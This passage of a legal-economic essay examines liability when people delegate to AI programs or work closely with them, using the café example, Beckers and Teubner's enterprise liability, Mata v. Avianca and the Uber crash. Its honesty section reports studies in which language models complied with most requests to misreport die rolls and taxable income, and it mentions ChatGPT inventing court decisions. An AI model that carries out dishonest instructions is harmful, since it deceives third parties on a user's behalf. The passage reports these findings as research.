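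A different split would not make the loss less likely. A user who bears a share *s* of the loss stops spending when √*x* reaches 10*s*, and the developer stops when √*y* reaches 10(1 − *s*). The two square roots always add up to 10, so the probability of the loss is 0.3 however a court divides the damages. The only advantage of an equal split is that it costs the least, since the two parties together spend 50 to reach that probability, while a user who bears the whole loss spends 100.

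The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the general problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) describes it as the problem of how to pay team members who can observe the team's output but not each other's effort. For all of them to work as hard as they should, each would have to receive the whole value of any extra output. But their shares can only add up to one, so at least some of them receive less and do too little. In the example, the output is safety, and the user and developer would each spend 100 on care only if each had to bear the full 1,000.

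The study notes *Holmstrom (1999)* mention two solutions. Holmström's own solution is to bring in an outsider, called a budget breaker, so that the shares no longer have to add up to one. A court could make the user and the developer pay 1,000 each and give the second 1,000 to the state. Both would then spend 100 on care. However, they would save 1,000 by compensating the victim privately before anyone sued, and if they expected to do that, the extra payment would lose its effect.

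The other solution is monitoring. If the user can verify what the developer spends on care, a contract is enough. Suppose the user is liable for the whole loss. Without testing by the developer, the user's cost is 400, with 100 for care and 300 in expected damages. If the developer spends 100 on testing, the user's cost falls to 200. The user would pay up to 200 for this testing. At any price between 100 and 200, both are better off, and the total cost is 300.

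Recourse can achieve the same thing without a contract. The user pays the victim and can recover the 1,000 from the developer if the developer spent less than 100 on care. The developer then spends 100 to avoid liability, and the user, who expects to bear any remaining loss, also spends 100. This works only because the right to recover depends on the developer's care. If the user could always recover everything, the user would spend nothing on care, and the total cost would be 400 again.

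Anyone can test whether a program asks before it signs a contract, or whether a data host delays deletions by 48 hours, as Railway now does, but it is much harder to tell whether a company trained a model carefully. A café owner also has little chance of negotiating with a large software company, whose standard terms may cap its liability. For such users, a right of recourse that the law provides is more useful than the freedom to write a contract. It also has a better chance of working than an employer's right to recover from an employee, because a software company is more likely to be worth suing. Sykes cites evidence that employers very rarely use their right, and one reason is that suing and collecting can cost more than it brings in.

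The example also illustrates Shavell's point about poor defendants. Suppose the user owns only 400 and the developer takes no care. Under strict liability, the user spends 16 on care, and the total cost rises to 436. Under a negligence rule that requires spending 100 on care, the user spends the 100, because taking less care would cost the user at least 184. The total cost falls to 400, but in the 30 percent of cases where the loss still happens, the victim gets nothing from the user.

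### Honesty and the dial

The principals discussed so far did not want the harm to occur, but a principal may profit from an agent's misconduct and hope for more of it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people are more willing to cheat when a machine does it for them.

Their first study had 597 participants. Each participant saw the results of ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a machine and instructed it in one of three ways:

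| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 participants, people in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

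The researchers had expected more cheating when people trained the machine or set the dial, because people could then get a dishonest result without saying exactly what they wanted. But honesty also fell when people had to write the dishonest rule themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Vagueness therefore explains much of the cheating, but perhaps not all of it.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. Another 975 participants acted as the human agents, and many refused to cheat even though complying would have earned them more. By contrast, when the instructions asked for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time, and GPT-4,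 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98 percent of the time.

The fourth study replaced the dice with earnings that participants had to declare for a 35 percent tax, which went to the Red Cross. In this task, people did ask for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 83 percent of the income and human agents to declare 85 percent. The models complied with about 60 percent of the requests for full cheating. Across the dice and tax tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 percent of such requests.

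These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also found that warnings could reduce compliance. A message added to the user's instructions that explicitly prohibited misreporting was more effective than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Such a message works for a die roll, where everyone knows in advance what cheating would look like, but a developer could not write one for every task a general-purpose program might perform.

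### Vague instructions and liability

The results for the dial are a problem for rules based on fault. A café owner who tells a program to lie to a roaster has plainly done wrong, but one who moves a dial towards "lowest price" may get the same lie and can say, perhaps truthfully, that they never wanted it. To win under a fault-based rule, the roaster would have to show what the owner meant or should have foreseen. Vicarious liability avoids this question, which is one of the better arguments for it, but Shavell found that a negligence rule gets more care from people who cannot pay.

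The experiments do not show that liability would have made the participants more honest. Participants kept what they gained and faced no claim for damages, so the results show how people delegate when dishonesty pays. The first two studies also involved only a few cents per roll. Köbis and colleagues did not test punishment either. Whether other people would punish a principal less for cheating through a machine than in person is a separate question.

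A further experiment casts doubt on a standard argument for vicarious liability, that principals will select good agents. Participants could choose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A principal who profits from an agent's lies will choose agents that lie unless liability removes the profit. If a lie saves the café 2,000 euros and the roaster has a one in ten chance of proving it, damages of 2,000 euros would cost the owner only 200 on average. Such cases may be easier to prove when the agent is a machine, because delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, as Köbis and colleagues note.

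The researchers recommend that people always have the option of doing a task themselves, and that designers avoid controls that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction. The developer usually designs those controls. A rule that made only the user pay would give the developer little reason to replace them, especially if customers liked them.

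## When human and algorithm work too closely to be told apart

When someone sets a dial, even carelessly, the setting and what the machine does next are separate acts, and a court can examine each. Suppose instead that the café owner and the program work together on a blog post about local coffee suppliers, as closely as the person and the writing assistant did on the letter of complaint. After forty exchanges, the post contains a false accusation against a rival supplier. This case differs from version B only in that the program did not act alone.

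### Three things the model needs

Before a court can hold a principal liable for an agent's wrong, it must identify something the agent did. A café is liable for a customer's burns because its waiter spilled the coffee. But the program may not have written any sentence of the blog post alone. If a judge looked only at the last change to the false passage, liability would depend on who happened to make it.

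The court also needs a principal who is separate from that act. Principals give instructions and answer for how someone else carries them out. The café owner gave instructions but also wrote half the post, and many of the owner's ideas were reactions to the program's suggestions.

Finally, the claimant has to trace the damage to the agent's act. Courts usually test this by asking what would have happened without the act. But without the program's third suggestion, the owner would have typed something else and the program would have responded to that, so nobody can know whether the finished post would have been harmless or even more damaging.

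Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations*, conclude that models of individual accountability fail in such cases because no linear connection remains between the joint result and the steps that led to it. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, take a similar view of therapy in which machines play a part. They call action that people and machines produce jointly "co-agency", and argue that responsibility for it arises in the relationship and cannot belong to either party alone. That may describe such work well, but a patient who wants compensation still needs a person or organization to sue.

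### The Panama Papers case

Beckers and Teubner would let the patient do almost exactly that. Their main example is the partly invented Panama Papers case, in which journalists and software wrongly accuse a company during an investigation of illegal tax practices. The software marks, categorises and selects documents as its makers intended, and the journalists diligently review what it gives them. Beckers and Teubner see this as collective responsibility, in which a group acts unlawfully although each member behaves correctly.

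They do not explain how the mistake happened, but it is easy to imagine. The software might group the papers of two companies with nearly identical names, because such papers usually belong together. The journalists verify that the documents are genuine and ask for more like the most suspicious ones. The software finds some in the innocent company's files, which looks like confirmation.

One weakness of the example is that somebody at the newspaper decided to print the accusation, and that act is easy to identify. Where the law makes publishers liable for falsehoods however careful they were, the company can sue the newspaper. It goes uncompensated only where it must prove carelessness, or where careful journalists have a defence. Lawmakers often protect careful journalists so that they will dare to report on powerful people. Making a newspaper pay because it used software would need a reason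 strong enough to override that choice.

Beckers and Teubner call their solution enterprise liability. It applies only if the conditions for principal-agent liability are not met, and it has six conditions of its own:

1. Humans and machines cooperate.
2. They reach an unlawful decision.
3. Their activities are densely intertwined.
4. Because of this, nobody can attribute the decision to either the human or the algorithm.
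5. Nobody can establish a causal link between any individual action and the damage.
6. There is proof that the collective decision caused the damage.

A court would first attribute the wrongful act to the hybrid as a collective actor, so it would not have to work out who contributed what. But a hybrid owns nothing, so the court would then pass the cost on to the people and companies behind it, including the producer, the programmers, the traders and the human members of the hybrid. Their shares would depend on how much they benefit economically from the hybrid and how much control they have. Beckers and Teubner have considered making the hybrid itself a bearer of rights and duties, but prefer this less radical version for now.

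The sharing rule resembles market-share liability, which, as García-Micó notes, American law developed in the 1980s for victims of the drug diethylstilbestrol. Women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy often could not find out which company had made the pills, so courts let them recover from manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. (Beckers and Teubner reserve their compensation fund for damage by interconnected algorithms without human involvement.)

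### Who pays first, and how much

Under Beckers and Teubner's formal rule, the producer is primarily liable as the hub of the network. A producer who has paid can then recover from the other members according to their shares. But earlier in the article they make every member liable for its own share, and put the producer first only as an exception, when one company coordinates the network by contract. In the Panama Papers case, they say the accused company could sue the central member, which might be either the news organisation or the maker of the software.

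Reviewers of their book have also read the rule in different ways. According to García-Micó, the court would hold liable whichever business in the network has control and benefits most, usually the manufacturer. Ochs (2025), a sociologist who reviewed the German edition, reports that victims could turn to any member as a "one stop shop", and that member would pay and then recover from the others.

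The choice matters most when a member has no money. If each member owes only its own share, the accused company must sue all of them and loses whatever the insolvent ones owed. The one-stop version, like joint and several liability, avoids this but could leave a small software firm paying for a newsroom's mistake.

The shares themselves are uncertain, because Beckers and Teubner give no formula for combining benefit and control. Suppose the accusation costs the company 200,000 euros, and the only two members are the newspaper, with 80 percent of the benefit and 40 percent of the control, and the producer, with the rest. If the court averages the two percentages, the newspaper's share is 60 percent, or 120,000 euros. If it multiplies them and rescales the results so that they add up to one, the newspaper's share is

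(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73 percent,

or about 145,000 euros. Both methods seem reasonable.

Control is also hard to measure in a regime that exists because nobody can separate the members' contributions. A court could measure it by lasting powers, such as the power to change the software or stop a story, rather than by who did what on the day. That would produce a usable number, but sharing the loss would still weaken each member's reason to take care, as Holmström found for teams.

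### Counting the human's decisions

A court that applied these rules would need a way to tell dense interaction from loose. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact vocabulary from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In the paper, the human is that source, and the whole system is a program *T* with oracle *f*, where *f* is the function by which the human turns questions into answers. The human can also answer with a stop symbol, which ends the process without output.

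A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different final outputs. The option to stop does not count. Chiodo and colleagues then distinguish three arrangements by the number of real questions, and illustrate them with a route planner:

| Arrangement | Real questions | Route planner | Mathematical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or ignores a single route | Total function |
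| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the output | The driver picks the fastest or most economical of several routes | Many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The driver wants to visit a sibling, and the planner asks when and why, then perhaps suggests the train | Turing reduction |

The number of messages can be a misleading measure of how involved an interaction is. If a program always asks the same 20 yes-or-no questions, it could in theory present all 2^20 combinations of answers, just over a million, as one menu. Chiodo and colleagues therefore place such a questionnaire close to endpoint action, although no human could read the menu. In full involved interaction, nobody can say in advance how many questions there will be. The café's blog post is an example, because each change determines what comes next.

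Chiodo and colleagues think that designers should aim for involved interaction in high-stakes work, or at least endpoint action. A program that can query a human only once needs that human to be very capable. Repeated queries let a program solve more problems with the same human and give the human more chances to notice a mistake. In credit scoring, for example, the program could query the human about whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, instead of presenting a finished score that the human can hardly assess.

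They argue that this close collaboration brings an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. The more questions the program asks the human, the more paths the system can take, which makes its behaviour harder to predict and, in their view, equally hard to explain afterwards. Each human answer changes the program's next step, and each step changes how the human sees the problem, so even a full log might not show which contribution mattered.

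The second half of this argument is less convincing than the first. Nobody can predict a game of chess, because it has too many possible continuations, but a good player can often identify the losing move from the record. Likewise, a human and a program can work together in many possible ways, but a log records the path they took. "Trade-off" is also a strange name for what Chiodo and colleagues describe, because in their account, involved interaction makes it harder both to explain the result and to assign responsibility for it. They seem to have found a conflict between giving the human more influence during the work and being able to divide up the blame later.

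They are right about one difficulty that does not arise in chess. To find out whether a human's answer mattered, an investigator would like to rerun the process with a different answer. The program in their model is deterministic, so that part of the process could be rerun exactly. But the human would also have answered all the later questions differently, and nobody can find out what those answers would have been.

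### *Mata v. Avianca*

In 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had exchanged a series of messages with ChatGPT, including one asking whether a case was real. If density depended on the amount of back-and-forth, this interaction would be fairly dense.

The court had no trouble identifying the lawyers' failure. *Acting with AI* recounts that it found they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers by submitting fake cases, and that they kept defending the cases after others had questioned whether they existed. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. However the brief was produced, the lawyers had a duty to look up the decisions before filing it, and a legal database would have shown within minutes that the cases did not exist.

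Close cooperation between a human and an algorithm can therefore end in a step that one person takes alone. *Mata* and the Panama Papers case differ mainly at that step, because the lawyers failed to check and the journalists checked properly. If the journalists had not opened the documents that supposedly proved the accusation, the company would not need a theory of hybrids to win its case.

The court was not asked whether the developer shares the blame, and the lawyers' failure does not settle it. *Acting with AI* would make the answer depend on the interface. If the interface presented invented decisions as if retrieved from a database, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it labelled them as unverified text, with a warning to check them, the lawyers would bear the main responsibility. In either case, a judge could still apply ordinary negligence law to each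 party separately.

### When the program gives the orders

Some programs now assign tasks to people. *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes software from the company Vara that sorts mammograms. It decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. A 2022 study by Leibig and colleagues found that this arrangement was better at detecting cancer and avoiding false alarms than either the software or the radiologist alone. Fügener and colleagues found in the same year that people and software did better together when the software decided who should do what, because people are poor judges of their own abilities.

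Guggenberger and colleagues call the software the principal and the human the agent. They reviewed 19 papers and interviewed 13 experts to find out where such relationships go wrong. Some of the problems resemble the usual principal-agent problems. The human often cannot see why the program has assigned a task, and the program may lack information about how tired or skilled the human is. The program can improve by learning from the human's corrections, but people who dislike it might use those corrections to influence it. All 13 experts thought that a human must be able to take back control, but they found it difficult to say when, partly because people cannot easily tell from an opaque program's instructions that it has started to fail.

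These are roles only in the economic sense. In law, the radiologist's principal is the hospital, which employs the radiologist and chose the software. If the program wrongly clears a mammogram that the radiologist never sees, the radiologist has done nothing wrong, and the claim is against the hospital or the software's maker. If the program refers the mammogram and the radiologist carelessly misses the tumour, the hospital is liable as the radiologist's employer.

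Reversing the direction of delegation therefore does not by itself make the interaction dense, because the records show who decided each case. The two contributions are harder to separate if the program also learns from the radiologist. Suppose the radiologist correctly dismisses a hundred shadows between January and April, and as a result the program clears a similar-looking tumour in May. The program's mistake then comes partly from the radiologist's correct decisions.

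### How well people check

Beckers and Teubner's example assumes that the journalists checked the software's work diligently. Lawmakers often rely on such checks. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that more than forty US government policies require a human to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions. The three disagree about how far to trust algorithms, but they agree that regulators often add the human carelessly. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators notice that a machine lacks some human ability and add a human to supply it, without considering that the two together will have problems that neither has alone.

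The evidence on such checks is not encouraging. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Ben Green, which found that human oversight generally fails to fix the basic flaws of controversial government algorithms, while making them look legitimate and shielding agencies and vendors from blame. They also cite a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova, which suggests that involving a human makes people more willing to use an algorithm but can make the decisions less accurate. The experiments on detecting lies and skin cancer that Dowding and Taylor describe gave mixed results, so how well people check seems to depend heavily on the task.

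Responsibility also depends on working conditions. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms past the AI security scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where staff search by hand anyone the scanners flag. Early reports blamed human error. But if the scanners flagged many people who had no weapons, as Chiodo and colleagues suggest, the staff would have been tired and had little reason to expect the next person to be armed.

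This weakens the idea that everyone in a hybrid may have been careful. If a firm knows that people stop checking properly after two hundred false alarms and still designs the job that way, a court can call the design careless. Chiodo and colleagues cite a list of what a human needs for effective oversight: an understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. A claimant could use it almost as a checklist. In many cases where human and algorithm work together and nobody seems to be at fault, the employer probably expected too much of its staff.

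### Whom people blame

People tend to blame the human for accidents in which a human and a machine shared control. In an early study, Awad and colleagues (2020) described fatal crashes of cars under shared control. When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found a similar effect beyond cars. Across four studies, 1,801 participants judged cases in which a team made a morally significant mistake and it was unclear which member was responsible. They assigned more responsibility to a human who had worked with an AI system than to one who had worked with another human. This was true for both serious and minor harm, and even when participants imagined themselves as the team member, although people usually judge themselves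 more leniently. This seems to be because people see the AI system as less autonomous, so the human looks like the only one who could have chosen otherwise.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used more extreme stories to separate the type of actor from the role it plays. In one experiment, half the participants read that an AI system told a human to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the human did so. The other half read that the AI system told the human only to make money, and the human decided to hack banks. An earlier experiment in the paper had reversed the roles, so the paper could compare a human and an AI system that made the same decision. It relates its results to an earlier finding that people blame a system less than a human or a company for an identical decision.

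These experiments measure opinions about short stories, not judgments reached after days of evidence. They matter most when the evidence does not show who caused the harm, because a judge or jury then has little besides such opinions to rely on. The experiments suggest that the blame will fall on the employee working with the software, even though the company might expect it to fall on the software. The researcher M. C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the rest.

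The best-known example is the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car, in March 2018. Uber was testing the car with an employee at the wheel. Prosecutors charged the employee, who had allegedly been watching a phone. Uber faced no criminal liability, although investigators had criticised its safety culture. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making the human a scapegoat in this way, and would hold someone in that position solely liable only for deliberate or seriously negligent behaviour.

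### Pleading density

Under Beckers and Teubner's rules, someone has to decide whether an interaction was dense, because that determines who pays. The user alone is liable, as principal, if the interaction was loose, but if it was dense, the producer usually pays first and the user owes only a share. A user who is sued will therefore argue that the work was too intertwined to separate, while the producer will argue that the program carried out the user's instruction. The victim, who didn't see how the user and the program worked together, has to guess whether to sue the user or the producer.

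Users could also create density on purpose. A firm might make its staff click through fifty suggestions for each document so that every document looked like joint work. Chiodo and colleagues recognise the danger of such a façade, in which a program prompts a human to add one and one, or requests an answer to a serious question and then discards it. They admit that it is hard in practice to verify which kind of arrangement a company has.

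In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered lenders that relied heavily on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. European data protection law generally prohibits decisions made by a machine alone if they seriously affect people. A lender's employee apparently made the final decision, but Chiodo and colleagues explain that it counted as solely automated because the employee looked only at the score. A court could apply the same reasoning to a user who argues that their work and the algorithm's were too entangled to separate, and ask whether the user's contributions ever changed anything.

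The simplest protection for victims is to let them sue the user and the producer together, and to require those two to prove how the work was divided, since they have the records. Without such a rule, Beckers and Teubner's fourth and fifth conditions, which require that nobody can attribute the decision or trace its cause, are dangerous. If claimants had to prove these conditions, they would need evidence held by the defendants to show that the answers can't be found.

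Working closely with an algorithm is an even better defence under present law. Where liability depends on fault, the claimant must usually show who was careless, and defendants who can blame each other may both escape liability.

### What a complete log would show

Investigators can use logs to separate human and machine contributions in fine detail, even when the two share control. In the Uber crash, they could establish what the car and the driver were each doing at every moment. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, at one point as another vehicle. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before. The driver, who had been looking down for about six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

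A log of the café's blog post might be just as complete but less helpful. Suppose the program wrote, correctly, that one of the town's suppliers had sold mouldy beans, and the owner added, also correctly, that the café had stopped buying from a roaster called Bianchi in March. The program then put the two sentences next to each other to make the paragraph flow, and the owner approved the change. Readers will conclude that Bianchi sold the mouldy beans, which is false. The log shows who did what and when, but every sentence in the post is true, and the false impression comes from putting two of them together.

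Even here, the log shows that the program made the connection and that the owner had a chance to notice it. A court might decide that a careful person would have noticed, making this ordinary negligence. Complete logs would probably let courts decide many cases that now seem too tangled to judge. In the remaining cases, the court would see every step and find nothing wrong with any of them. More evidence would not help the claimant there, because nobody breached a duty.

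### Whether joint liability would be enough

Courts have long dealt with harm that has several possible authors. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from *Barker v Corus*, a 2006 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and medicine could not tell whose fibres had caused it. The judges held every employer liable that had materially increased the risk, in proportion to the exposure. An employer responsible for 30 percent of the exposure paid 30 percent of the damages. (Parliament changed this for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim can claim the whole amount from any one of the employers.)

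Sharing liability this way would work well for a human and a program if the people behind both had been careless and nobody could tell whose carelessness had done the damage. It would not help the company in the Panama Papers case. The employers in *Barker* had all wrongly exposed their workers, and the only uncertainty was about causation. The journalists and the software's makers had done nothing wrong, so they have no liability to share. American law on concerted action, which *Acting with AI* proposes as a model, also requires a wrongful act before it makes people liable for helping someone else or pursuing a common plan.

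Enterprise liability therefore mostly adds liability without fault. As with limited legal capacity, a legislature could achieve this directly, here by making users and producers jointly liable. Nobody would then have to decide whether the human and the program had become a collective actor.

Some sociologists also doubt that human and algorithm become a single actor. Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, agrees with much of Teubner's earlier essay but objects to turning a flow of communication into a collective actor. Bora compares legal responsibility to the vanishing point in a perspective drawing, where the lines have to meet for the picture to work but nothing needs to exist. The law likewise needs a point where the search for causes and culprits stops, and it can choose one without claiming to have found an actor there. Bora was writing mainly about computer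 networks, but the argument applies to hybrids at least as well. Ochs notes a related inconsistency in Beckers and Teubner, who use one theory that strictly separates technology from society and another that denies the separation. Ochs still thinks the liability rules are coherent and that lawyers need not worry.

The idea of a collective actor has one practical use. A court that cannot find fault with any single step still has to decide whether the result was wrongful, and it can do so by asking what a competent newsroom, including its software, would have published. Courts already judge companies in much this way, so if the newspaper is a company, a court could treat the journalists and their software as parts of its operation and ask whether the newspaper as a whole met that standard. The idea of a hybrid is most useful when the human and the software's maker belong to different organisations,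 as in the café.

### The café's blog post

The café's owner read the post and published it. On the tool view, this is enough to make it the owner's statement, however many of the words came from the program. If Bianchi's claim for damages depends on carelessness, the log of the mouldy beans would be the main evidence.

Under Beckers and Teubner's regime, Bianchi could claim from the software's producer if a court accepted that the human and the software had worked too closely for their contributions to be separated. The producer would pay and then recover the café's share. That share might be large, since the café was going to profit from the post and the owner could have stopped it with one click. The producer would also have a good argument that the regime does not apply, because the log shows that a human made the final decision alone.

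The result would be different if the owner had let the program publish each paragraph as soon as they had finished it together. The owner would then have had no final review of their own, and it would be much harder to say whose statement the accusation was. Under a fault-based rule, a careful owner might avoid damages for the same reason as the journalists, but a court might also find that it was careless to give up the final review.
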